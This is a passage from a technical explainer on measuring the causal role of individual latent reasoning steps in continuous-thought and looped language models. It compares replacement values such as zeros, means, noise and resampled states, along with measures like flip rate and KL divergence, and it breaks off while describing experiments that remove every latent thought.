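# Causal interventions on individual latent reasoning steps

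## Latent reasoning steps and how to intervene on them

Language models usually solve multi-step problems by writing out the steps before the answer. This text, the chain of thought, gives the model intermediate results to build on, and people can read it. Some newer models use latent reasoning, which means they do the intermediate work in vectors of numbers and write only the answer. Each unit of this reasoning, called a latent step, is either a continuous thought or an iteration. A continuous thought is a hidden vector that goes back into the model as its next input in place of a word. An iteration is one pass through a block of layers that the model applies repeatedly with the same weights.

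Researchers can't read a latent step as text, but they can test whether it affects the model's answer by changing it. In such an intervention, they set the step's vector to a chosen value, let the model compute everything that follows, and compare the new answer with the old one. An ablation is an intervention that removes the information in a step, either by deleting the step or by overwriting it with something uninformative, such as zeros.

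### What a transformer stores while it runs

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector there. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call its value at a given layer and position a hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix W turns the hidden state h_t at position t into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax(W h_t) gives the probabilities for the next token.

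Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, so within one pass through the stack, an earlier position can affect a later one only through its keys and values.

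Positions in these models cannot attend to later positions, so the keys and values of earlier positions stay the same when a new token arrives. Software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache complicates removing a reasoning step because it keeps a second trace of the work done at a position, separate from the final hidden state.

### Feeding a hidden state back: Coconut and CODI

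A model that writes out its reasoning reduces its last hidden state to a single token at each position, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which skips the token and uses the last hidden state directly as the next input.

A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. If the marker is at position i, the inputs are e(x_1), …, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, …, where e(x) is the embedding of token x and each h is a continuous thought. A second marker switches the model back to text. Hao and colleagues tried a classifier that decided when to stop and found that a constant number of thoughts worked about as well.

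Training starts with written reasoning and removes it in stages. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, with a fixed number of thoughts per step. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Hao and colleagues used two thoughts per step and ended with six thoughts and no written reasoning. The training loss counts only the text after the thoughts, so a thought has to help predict that text but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut solved 34.1% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer immediately and 42.9% for one that wrote out its reasoning. Without the staged training, Coconut solved 14.4%.

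Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept the feedback loop and changed the training. CODI also places a small two-layer network and a normalisation step between the hidden state and the next input. One model learns two tasks at the same time. In the teacher task it learns to write the correct reasoning and the answer. In the student task it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A further loss term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", and does so at every layer:

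L_KD = (1/M) Σ_l | h_l(teacher) − h_l(student) |

Here M is the number of layers, and the gradient flows only into the student's side. GPT-2 reached 43.7% accuracy on GSM8K with this term and 24.5% without it, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning.

Shen and colleagues match the teacher and student only at that colon, although later accounts sometimes describe the teacher as guiding the student at particular reasoning steps. No continuous thought has its own target, so researchers who remove the third thought cannot assume that it does the job of the third written step.

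### Repeating a block of layers: Huginn and Ouro

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, deepen the computation without lengthening the sequence. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) contrasts them with methods like Coconut, which add positions to the context.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and three groups of layers. Two layers (the prelude, P) embed the prompt, four layers (the recurrent block, R) run repeatedly, and two more (the coda, C) turn the result into next-token probabilities:

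e = P(x)
s_0 = random noise
s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1, …, r
p = C(s_r)

With r = 32 iterations, the eight physical layers amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations at random during training, with a mean of about 32, so that the model would work at different depths. Huginn solved none of the GSM8K problems with one iteration, but solved 34.8% with 32 iterations under strict matching of the answer format.

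*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters. Each model applies its whole stack of layers up to four times. The first pass takes the token embeddings as input, and each later pass takes only the output of the previous one, h_t = F(h_{t−1}). After every pass, a small gate computes a probability of stopping there.

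The two designs respond differently to an intervention. If researchers set Huginn's state to zero at every position after iteration 5, the model can start over in its remaining iterations, because the prompt embedding e enters again at iteration 6. Geiping and colleagues chose this design partly because it encourages the state to settle in the same place from any random start, so the model may also recover from an early disturbance. The same edit in Ouro would erase the prompt, because Ouro's equation has no term that reintroduces it. An edit may also change when the gate stops the iterations, so a fair comparison fixes their number in the edited and unedited runs.

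### Latent reasoning as a causal model

A structural causal model is a list of variables with a function for each one that computes it from others. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, write latent reasoning in this form. With x for the problem, h_1 to h_T for the latent steps and y for the answer:

h_t = f_t(h_1, …, h_{t−1}, x)
y = g(h_1, …, h_T, x)

Their full version adds a noise term to each line, for models that sample at random. The changed run should then use the same noise as the original, or some of the difference between the two runs will be due to chance. Huginn's random starting state is one source of this noise.

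In a causal model of latent reasoning, the functions are the network's own computations, whereas in medicine or economics they are guesses. Anyone with the weights can run these computations as often as they like, with any value substituted. If two runs use the same noise and differ only in one edit, the edit caused any difference in the answer. It is harder to say what the edit removed or added.

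The operation do(h_t := v) replaces h_t with v, leaves every earlier state unchanged, and recomputes all later states and the answer. Li and colleagues describe this as keeping the downstream computation unchanged, meaning that the functions that produce the later states stay the same, though the states themselves can all change.

Holding the later states at their original values is a different experiment. In a toy model with h_1 = x, h_2 = h_1 + 3 and y = h_1 + h_2, the input x = 5 gives states of 5 and 8 and an answer of 13.

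- Under do(h_1 := 0) with everything recomputed, h_2 becomes 3 and the answer becomes 3. The step has a total effect of 10.
- With h_1 set to 0 and h_2 held at 8, the answer becomes 8. The direct effect, which bypasses h_2, is 5.

In Coconut or CODI, an early thought can have a direct effect of this sort because the answer can draw on it directly through attention. In a looped model, the output for a given sequence depends only on the final state, so changing one iteration while holding the whole next state fixed will always give a measured effect of zero, however important the iteration was. A reported effect size therefore means little unless the reader knows whether later states were held fixed or allowed to change.

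### What an overwrite leaves behind

The causal model above treats h_t as one object, but a running transformer stores information from a continuous thought in two places, and an overwrite may change only one of them.

Consider the position that computes the thought h_t. It takes in the previous thought and works through the layers. At each layer it writes keys and values to the cache, and at the top it produces h_t, which becomes the input at the next position. Writing c_t for the keys and values from that position and c_x for those of the prompt gives a fuller description:

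(h_t, c_t) = F(h_{t−1}, c_1, …, c_{t−1}, c_x)
y = G(h_T, c_1, …, c_T, c_x)

Overwriting h_t changes the input at the next position and everything computed from it, but not c_t, which the model has already stored.

Suppose a word problem involves three boxes of four pens, and the model works out 12 at one latent step, in the sixth of its twelve layers. The keys and values that layers seven to twelve cache at that step can carry the 12. If researchers set the thought from that step to zero, the next step receives a blank input but can still attend to the cache and recover the number. The cache lacks only what the last layer adds, because that layer computes its keys and values from its input. An unchanged answer could therefore mean that the 12 was irrelevant or that it survived in the cache. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) lists such cache shortcuts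 among the ways a model can solve a task without relying on its thoughts.

"Removing a step" can therefore refer to several operations:

- overwriting the vector that enters the next position, and nothing else;
- overwriting that vector together with the cached keys and values of the position that computed it;
- deleting a position, so that no later position can attend to it;
- replacing the residual stream at one layer of one position, which changes the keys and values of the layers above and leaves those of the layers below.

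Aswal and colleagues use the last of these as their unit when they patch (copy an internal state from one run into another), and they identify each site by layer and position. Li and colleagues define a step as the last-layer vector that serves as an input embedding, so their variable excludes the cache of the position that produced it. A null result for one of these units does not carry over to the other. In CODI, it also matters whether an overwrite comes before or after the small network in the feedback loop, because zeros put in before that network usually do not come out as zeros.

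In looped models, the state after an iteration consists of one vector for each token position. Researchers can overwrite a single vector or all of them. If they overwrite only one, the same iteration's results remain at every other position, and attention can bring them back to the overwritten position in the next pass. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that standard implementations also store keys and values for each layer in each loop, which adds entries to the cache. Geiping and colleagues showed that Huginn can run with a smaller cache, in which later iterations overwrite the entries of earlier ones, with little loss of quality. What survives an intervention on an iteration may therefore depend on a memory setting unrelated to the experiment.

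### Necessity, sufficiency and the usual measures

A step is necessary for an answer if the answer changes when researchers remove the step and leave everything else in place. In symbols, y under do(h_t := r) differs from the original y, where y is the answer, h_t is the step, and r is the value that replaces it. The choice of r affects the result, because a value unlike anything the model normally produces can itself disrupt the model.

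To test whether a latent step is sufficient for an answer, researchers corrupt the other sources of information, for example by giving the model a different problem, and then copy in only that step from the original run. The step is sufficient if this restores the original answer.

A step can pass one test and fail the other. If two steps each carry the number 12 and the model needs only one of them, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the answer is the sum of two numbers held in separate steps, both steps are necessary and neither is sufficient. Li and colleagues use "sufficiency" differently. They stop the latent reasoning after k steps, decode an answer, and record the share of problems solved by that point. Their test measures how early a correct answer can be decoded, and it involves no corrupted run.

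Four measures are common. The change in accuracy is the simplest, and it can hide a great deal. Take 100 problems, of which the model solves 40, and suppose an ablation has this effect:

| | Right after ablation | Wrong after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 28 | 12 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 48, of which 6 with a different wrong answer |

Accuracy is 40% before and 40% after. Judged by accuracy alone, the step did nothing. Yet 30 of the 100 answers changed: 12 from right to wrong, 12 from wrong to right, and 6 from one wrong answer to another. The flip rate, the share of problems whose final answer changes in either direction, is 30%. Li and colleagues use it as their main measure of necessity:

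Flip(t) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ỹ_i ≠ y_i]

Here y_i is the original answer to problem i, ỹ_i is the answer after the intervention at step t, and the bracket equals 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The change in accuracy cannot exceed the flip rate and is often much smaller. A high flip rate shows that the answers depend on the step, but not that the step helps, since a step that hurt as often as it helped could have the same flip rate.

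Both of these measures miss changes that don't alter the answer. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still gives that answer. The change in log-probability, ln 0.6 − ln 0.9 ≈ −0.41, captures the drop.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two whole distributions. For original probabilities P and changed probabilities Q over the possible answers a, it is

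KL(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln [P(a)/Q(a)]

With two possible answers, a shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) gives a divergence of about 0.23. The divergence also rises when probability moves between wrong answers. If the probabilities of three answers, the first of them correct, go from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the probability of the correct answer stays the same, but the divergence is still about 0.04. A large divergence therefore shows that the output changed, but is little evidence of whether the model got better or worse at the problem.

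For answers of several tokens, Li and colleagues supply the correct answer one token at a time, compute the divergence at each token, and take the average. Supplying the text in this way, known as teacher forcing, keeps an early difference in wording from spoiling the rest of the comparison. Aswal and colleagues turn the divergence into a score for sufficiency. They measure how far the corrupted run is from the original, and how far it still is once they have restored a state:

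recovery = 1 − KL(original‖patched) / KL(original‖corrupted)

If the corruption produces a divergence of 2.0 and the patch reduces it to 0.5, the recovery is 0.75. A score of 1 means full restoration and 0 means none, while a negative score means the patch moved the output further away.

### When there is no written step

A reader can check a written step such as "600 × 30 / 100 = 180" without access to the model's internals. Written reasoning is known to be unfaithful sometimes, so the model may have reached its answer another way. Even so, as Aswal and colleagues point out, people can monitor written reasoning for signs of harmful behaviour, and latent reasoning removes that record.

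One substitute for intervening on the vectors is to decode them. Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's continuous thoughts into vocabulary tokens and checked whether the five top-scoring tokens included the intermediate results of the reference solution. Among the problems CODI had solved, they found matches for 97.1% of one-step problems and 75.0% of three-step problems. Aswal and colleagues found similar decodable numbers in comparison models trained without the feedback loop, or without CODI's training method. Decoding a number from a vector does not show that the answer depends on that vector.

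High accuracy also does not show that a model's continuous thoughts carry out its reasoning. Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, a test of logical reasoning over chains of statements. When Hao and colleagues trained the model with the same curriculum but used learned filler tokens in place of the continuous thoughts, it scored 96.6%.

An intervention directly tests whether a model's answer depends on a latent reasoning step by changing the step's vector and recording what happens to the answer. The result is an effect size for a particular edit on a particular set of problems, not a statement that a reader could check for truth. It is therefore unclear how much such tests can reveal about a model's reasoning when there is no written step to read.

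## What to put in place of a removed state

When researchers remove a latent step, they have to supply another vector, called the replacement value, because the later layers still need an input. The effect of step t is defined only relative to this value, since each choice poses a different what-if question. Researchers use zeros to ask what the model would answer if the step had produced a blank vector. They use an average over many problems to ask what it would answer if the step had produced its usual output, with nothing specific to this problem. They use a vector from another problem to ask what would happen if the step had produced its output for that problem instead.

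Deleting the steps requires no replacement value, but it still tests a counterfactual, so it isn't a neutral baseline for the other interventions. Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts from Coconut and CODI by skipping the feedback loop. The models then had to answer straight after the question, although their training had ended on problems with a full set of thoughts.

### Opposite verdicts on the same step

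Suppose a latent step is a vector with two coordinates, (a, b). On every problem a is 4, while b is +1 on half the problems and −1 on the other half. The mean state is therefore (4, 0). Two models produce these states and differ only in how their later layers use them.

- Model A has already found the answer from the prompt. It prints that answer if a is above 2, and an error message otherwise. It ignores b.
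- Model B has the same switch, but takes its answer from b. It prints "even" if b is zero or more and "odd" if b is negative.

| Replacement value | Flip rate, model A | Flip rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, (0, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Mean, (4, 0) | 0% | 50% |
| State from a random other problem | 0% | 50% |
| State from a problem with the same b | 0% | 0% |
| State from a problem with the opposite b | 0% | 100% |

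In model A, the step looks indispensable when its state is replaced with zeros and useless when it is replaced with the mean. Both measurements are correct, because the model depends on a signal that is the same for every problem and not on anything the step computed about the current one. Zeros also give the same result for both models, so they cannot distinguish a constant signal from a calculation. The mean and the random state can, but they understate how much model B relies on b, because half of the problems already had the answer that the replacement produces.

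*CALR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in RoT, a trained continuous latent reasoner. Deleting its latent vectors, or replacing them with random vectors of the same length, cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01. Replacing them with vectors from another problem left accuracy at 0.42, and replacing them with a constant left it at 0.43. *CALR* concludes that the vectors are interchangeable control signals and do not carry reasoning about the problem. Someone who had tried only deletion could easily have concluded the opposite. These edits changed all the latent vectors at once, so they don't show what any single step does. In a second system, which uses discrete latent codes, the choice of edit made little difference, and accuracy stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 under all four edits.

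### The replacement values in use

**Zeros** remove everything in the state, including whatever is the same on every problem. Their distance from the original state is ‖h_t‖, the length of that state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. In a Llama model, for example, a zero vector at the input produces a zero query in the first layer. Every earlier position then gets the same attention score, so the layer averages their values equally. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each input, so its first layer still receives a nonzero vector.

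*The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros are usually outside a network's normal range unless its training switched layers off at random. Zeros can also affect which parts of a model appear to matter. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting a model down to the components that a task needs, and more components had to stay when the rest were replaced with zeros than with averages.

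**The global mean**, μ, is an average over many problems and all latent steps. Replacing a state with μ removes what is specific to the problem and what distinguishes that step from the others. **The step mean**, μ_t, averages only the states at step t, so it keeps what those states have in common across problems. If replacing a state with μ changes many answers but replacing it with μ_t changes few, the answers depend on something typical of that step but not specific to the problem.

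Replacing a state with its mean over a set of reference problems deletes information that varies across those problems and preserves information that is constant across them (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). For instance, a mean over addition problems still carries the information that the task is addition, if the states encode it.

Averages are usually closer to normal states than zeros are, but they are too short. The average squared length of the states equals the squared length of their mean plus their total variance:

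E‖h‖² = ‖μ‖² + Σ_j Var(h_j)

If half of the squared length comes from differences between problems, the mean state is only about 71% as long as a typical state. When the states form two separate clusters, their mean lies between them, where the model may never produce a state.

**Added Gaussian noise**, h_t + σε, perturbs the original state without removing it. The noise has a length of about σ√d, where d is the number of coordinates, so the same σ can be mild in one model and severe in another. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), a study of latent reasoning about chemistry, sets the noise relative to the root mean square of the state's coordinates. At a ratio of one, the noise is about as long as the state and nearly perpendicular to it. The noisy state is then about 1.41 times as long as the original and has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with it, so later layers may recover much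 of the information. An answer that survives added noise is therefore weak evidence that the model did not need the step.

A drop in accuracy under noise can also be hard to interpret. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes adding noise to the latent token just before the model starts its answer. Coconut's GSM8K accuracy with a Llama model fell from around 34% to around 20%. In a model with written reasoning, the same noise on the last token before the answer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The paper presents this contrast as evidence that latent models use shortcuts. But the model with written reasoning could still attend to its earlier steps, so the noise more likely disrupted the model at that position than removed the reasoning.

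**Noise around a mean**, such as μ_t + σε, removes the information about the problem. In one version, *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* draws each coordinate at random with the mean and variance it has across other problems. This restores the typical length, which the mean alone lacks, but not the correlations between coordinates, so the vector can still combine values that never occur together.

**A state from a random other problem** replaces this problem's information with another's, a method called resample ablation. The inserted vector is normal in itself because the model produced it, and *The Hydra Effect* calls the method probably the most principled of the common choices. It differs from mean replacement even when both use the same set of problems. Mean replacement averages the states and then runs the model once, which gives G(E[h]), where G is the rest of the model and h is the state.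 Resampling runs the model on each state and averages the effects, which gives E[G(h)]. The two results generally differ because G is not linear in a transformer.

**An average over problems that share an intermediate value** keeps that value while averaging out other differences between the problems. If a latent step should hold 16, researchers can average the states from other problems in which it should also hold 16. An average over problems in which it should hold 24 inserts a wrong number instead, and an average over many different values mostly averages the number out. Comparing the effects of same-value and different-value averages can test what the step contains, but researchers need to know the intermediate value in advance, so the method is limited to problems with a known solution path. Although they are still averages, these replacements keep more of what varies between problems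 than the step mean does, so they are often closer to normal states.

### Lost information and inserted information

Replacing a state can change the answer for two reasons, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. In deletion, the model loses information it needed. In spoofing, the new value inserts information, so later layers treat the problem as a different one or receive a contradictory mix of information unlike anything in training. Only the effect of deletion measures how much the model relied on the original state.

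Li and Janson call a replacement a total ablation if it is independent of the input. Zeros, means and states from random problems all qualify. Adding noise is a partial ablation, because the result still depends on the original state. Using an average over problems with the same intermediate value is also partial, because the average is chosen to match the input.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

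a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

M(x) is the model's normal output for input x, M(x; a) is its output with a in place of the component's value, and L is the loss. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacing the value with the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of theirs, which can't be lower than the best constant's. Any extra damage from another total ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

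Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right one of two names. They ablated attention heads and the other sublayers one at a time. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using its output on another random input. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component was therefore not due to lost information.

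Replacing the state with one from a random input did more damage than replacing it with the mean, even though the model really produces such states. A normal state from another problem carries information about the wrong problem, which can disrupt later layers more than an average that resembles no particular problem. A replacement can therefore be normal without being uninformative, or vice versa.

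Optimal ablation can settle on any vector, including one far from normal states, and that constant may make up for part of the step's contribution by steering the model towards common answers. The remaining damage is therefore best taken as a minimum estimate of that contribution. The method also takes more computation than the others, since researchers have to train a vector for every component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each vector at the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 training steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out data stops improving. The GPT-2 percentages may not carry over to latent reasoning, because an attention head adds one contribution among many to the residual stream, whereas a continuous thought is the whole input at its position.

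### Six replacements compared on CODI

In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested whether their results for individual latent steps depended on the replacement value. They used six:

- zeros, 0
- the global mean, μ
- the step mean, μ_t
- noise added to the original state, h_t + σε
- noise around the global mean, μ + σε
- noise around the step mean, μ_t + σε

The experiment overwrote one step at a time, recomputed everything after it and recorded the flip rate. Two heatmaps in the appendix show the results for CODI on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one for GSM8K and one for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

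Li and colleagues report that all six replacements gave a similar pattern across steps, though weaker or noisier ones usually lowered the flip rates. They conclude that their findings do not depend on one particular replacement, and they use zeros in the main experiments.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for choosing zeros. Zeros involve no random draws and no settings to tune, which makes the experiment easy to repeat. They also apply in the same way to every model, which Li and colleagues think makes comparisons between models fairer.

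The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker because the same replacement value can change states by different amounts. Overwriting a state with zeros moves it by its full length, which can differ between models and between steps. Li and colleagues warn in their limitations section that strong interventions such as zeroing may push the model away from its normal states.

The two heatmaps modestly support the claim of robustness. The main experiments cover twelve combinations of two training methods, three base models and these same two datasets. The heatmaps show only two of those combinations, and neither uses Coconut. The judgement that the profiles match is also qualitative, and with only six steps, two unrelated profiles would have the same highest step one time in six. On CommonsenseQA, flip rates in the main experiments were mostly below 0.1, which leaves less room for steps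 to differ. At a flip rate of 5% on its 1,221 test problems, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so small differences between steps could be due to chance.

None of the six replacements is a real state from another problem, the kind of replacement that left RoT's accuracy almost unchanged. The step mean might show whether CODI needs only a typical vector at some step, but a state swapped in from another problem would test this more directly. All six replacements also overwrite the same vector and leave the same cached keys and values in place, so they share any error that those keys and values cause.

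Evidence from ordinary transformers also gives reason for caution. Li and Janson ranked GPT-2's components by importance using several kinds of replacement. Their reference ranking used replacements taken from the same sentence with different names. Replacing with zeros gave a ranking that correlated at only 0.590 with this reference, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.828 for a random other input. In that setting, the choice of replacement changed the order of the components as well as the size of their effects.

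At most, the appendix supports claims about which steps matter more than others within CODI on one model. It does not support claims about absolute flip rates, because these varied with the replacement. It therefore does not support comparisons between Coconut and CODI, or between small and large models, which depend on those rates.

### Off-distribution states

An off-distribution state is an internal state unlike any that the model produces in normal use. The model wasn't trained on such states, so it may not handle them sensibly. If the answer changes when an off-distribution state replaces the original, the cause may be the missing information or the strange input.

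Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found what they call tentative evidence of this problem with noise. They corrupted prompts by either adding strong Gaussian noise to the key words or substituting similar words, then restored parts of the model one at a time. In a test of factual recall, the most important layers stood out two to five times as strongly with noise as with word substitution, though on some arithmetic tasks word substitution gave the sharper result. In another test, an attention head that normally helps with the task appeared to harm it under noise. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism.

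Mixing parts of two normal states can also produce an abnormal one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with states that fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and so outside the circle. Replacing a complete latent state avoids this, but the new state is still combined with a prompt and a cache from a different problem, and that combination is abnormal even though the state itself is normal.

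An abnormal state can even produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns a state to class A if the sum of three units is positive. Normal A states score 0.25 or 0.5, and normal B states score 0. Adding the difference between the class means to the two B states makes both score as A, as intended. In one of them, however, the edit switches on a hidden pathway, and the whole score comes from the third unit, which is inactive for every normal state of either class. When Grant and colleagues move the edited state back to the nearest mixture of normal A states, the effect disappears.

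Averaging can fail in the same network. Its two normal A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores 0, so the network does not assign it to class A as it does both normal states. Grant and colleagues built this network by hand, so it proves that hidden pathways can mislead researchers, but not how often they do.

An edit that produces an off-distribution state is harmless if the abnormal part lies in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an off-distribution state is a problem depends on the claim being tested. For example, if zeroing a latent step makes the model answer incorrectly, this supports the claim that the model cannot work with a zero vector there, whether or not zero vectors normally occur, but not that it needed what the step had calculated, because an unfamiliar input could have had the same effect.

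### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to take the replacement from a similar problem. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this over zeros, means and noise in most situations. Using a similar problem tends to keep the model closer to its normal states, and it lets researchers choose what changes. For example, replacing a state from "The Colosseum is in" with one from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question. For a latent reasoner, the equivalent is a word problem with the same wording and one different number. The result then applies only to the difference between the two problems, so a step that holds something they share will appear to do nothing.

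Researchers can also move an edited state back towards normal ones, as in the small network above, or design the edit to keep the state close to them. Grant and colleagues take the second approach for edits that change one variable within a state, such as a single number, by swapping only the directions that encode it. While learning those directions, they penalise edited states for their distance from an average of normal states with the intended values. In a synthetic test, this reduced a measure of the gap between edited and normal states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still had the predicted effect more than 99% of the time. The technique does not help when researchers replace a state with zeros, because it applies to edits that insert a particular value. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller gap reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

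Instead of replacing the state, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes rotating an early latent state slightly towards a chosen answer while keeping its length fixed. This avoids the abnormal lengths of zero and mean vectors. However, most of the state remains, so the edit tests whether changing the step can influence the answer, not whether the step is necessary.

### What to report

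Researchers who report a flip rate for a latent step should also report the exact replacement value and where they inserted it. A flip rate from a single replacement cannot distinguish the cases in the two-dimensional example. A useful minimum is to test the step mean and a state from another problem, with zeros added for comparison with earlier work. If zeros change many answers and the other two replacements change few, researchers can conclude that the model needs a vector of the usual kind at that step, but not that it needs the information computed there.

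The problems used to compute a mean should be separate from the test problems, because otherwise each test problem contributes to its own replacement. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* uses both kinds of mean and treats the one computed from the test problems only as a diagnostic. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backup components in GPT-2, handles random replacements well. It draws each random value once and uses it in both of the runs being compared, so a new draw cannot cause the difference between them. It also repeats its main analysis with zeros, means, resampled values and Gaussian values. Its own ranking method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four, while ranking components by single ablation scored between 0.603 (with zeros) and 0.753 (with means).

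A norm-matched random control checks whether the size of an edit explains its effect. If r is the replacement, researchers move the original state h_t by the same distance, ‖r − h_t‖, in a random direction. If this changes as many answers as the replacement did, the original effect may be due only to the size of the edit. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies the same idea to written reasoning by removing other features whose combined vector has a matching length. However, matching the length does not make a state normal, since RoT's accuracy collapsed under random vectors of the normal length.

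Grant and colleagues also recommend that researchers report how far their edits move the model from its normal states. For a latent step, this could be the distance from the replacement to the nearest normal state, reported alongside the usual distance between normal states and their nearest neighbours. They advise testing an edit in several contexts, because one that seems harmless on some problems may change the answers to others.

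When different replacements give conflicting results, researchers need a rule for what to conclude. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) counts a model as relying on its latent vectors only if its accuracy is significantly higher in normal operation than under every intervention. In one model, zeros lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and skipping the vectors lowered it by 2.2, both statistically significant. Replacing them with a random subregion of the image raised accuracy by 1.3 points, so the model failed the test. The rule keeps researchers from basing a claim of reliance on only the most damaging replacement. However, it should apply only to replacements that remove the information in question, because mild noise can leave that information in place, and a model that tolerates the noise may still depend on its latent steps.

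## Experiments that remove latent steps

Removal experiments differ in how much they remove. Li and colleagues overwrite one latent step with zeros and let the rest of the model run. Aswal and colleagues remove every step at once. Other researchers truncate the latent reasoning by stopping it after a chosen number of steps and making the model answer there. These designs test different claims, so a step can look important in one and unimportant in another.

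### Zeroing one step at a time

Li and colleagues zeroed each of the six latent steps, one at a time, in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Flip rates reached around 0.1 to 0.2 or higher in several of the models on GSM8K, but mostly stayed below 0.1 on CommonsenseQA. The rates also varied from step to step, and in several cases peaked in the middle of the sequence. Coconut generally had higher flip rates than CODI on the same base model, and stronger base models had lower rates.

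Zeroing a latent step changes some answers, so these models don't ignore their steps completely. But at a flip rate of 0.2, zeroing the step leaves four out of five answers unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that a few steps have much more influence than the others.

A flip rate does not show whether a step helped, although the test is also presented as showing which steps are necessary for a correct answer. GPT-2 models get more than half of the GSM8K problems wrong even with latent reasoning. When a model cannot solve a problem, it may give several numbers almost the same probability, and a small disturbance is then enough to change its answer. Many of the flips could therefore come from problems on which the step was not helping. Reporting flips from correct to incorrect separately from flips from incorrect to correct would show how many correct answers each step protects.

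The same issue affects the comparison between the two test sets. Li and colleagues take the higher flip rates on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA as a sign that arithmetic relies more on latent computation. That is plausible, but the answer formats also differ. A GSM8K answer can be any number, while a CommonsenseQA answer is one of five options, so a disturbance of the same size has more ways to change the answer on GSM8K.

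Differences between base models are also hard to interpret. A stronger model is likely to be more confident in its answers, which makes those answers harder to flip regardless of what the latent steps do. The larger models also received less training. For Coconut on GSM8K, GPT-2 had 25 passes through the data with written reasoning and 25 more with latent reasoning, while the larger models had only 5 and 10. A larger model might therefore depend less on its latent steps because it had less training with them.

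The peaks in the middle are more informative because they come from comparing steps within one model, but they still have more than one explanation. When researchers zero an early step, the damage can spread through all the later steps, but those steps can also recover the lost information from the prompt. When researchers zero the last step, no later step can spread the damage or repair it. A peak in the middle could reflect this balance, or the model could be doing its most important calculations there. Splitting the problems by the number of calculations they need would help distinguish these explanations, because a peak that marks a calculation should move when the solution gets longer.

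### Removing every thought

Zeroing one latent step leaves five others, any of which may carry the same information. Aswal and colleagues avoided this problem by skipping the feedback loop, so the model answered without any latent steps.

The experiments used two tasks, with a separate model trained for each. One was GSM8K, an arithmetic task, and the other was ProsQA, which the paper calls graph-hopping. A ProsQA problem gives a list of invented facts, such as "Every zumpus is a jompus", and asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to. The solver has to follow a chain of these facts from the individual to the right category.

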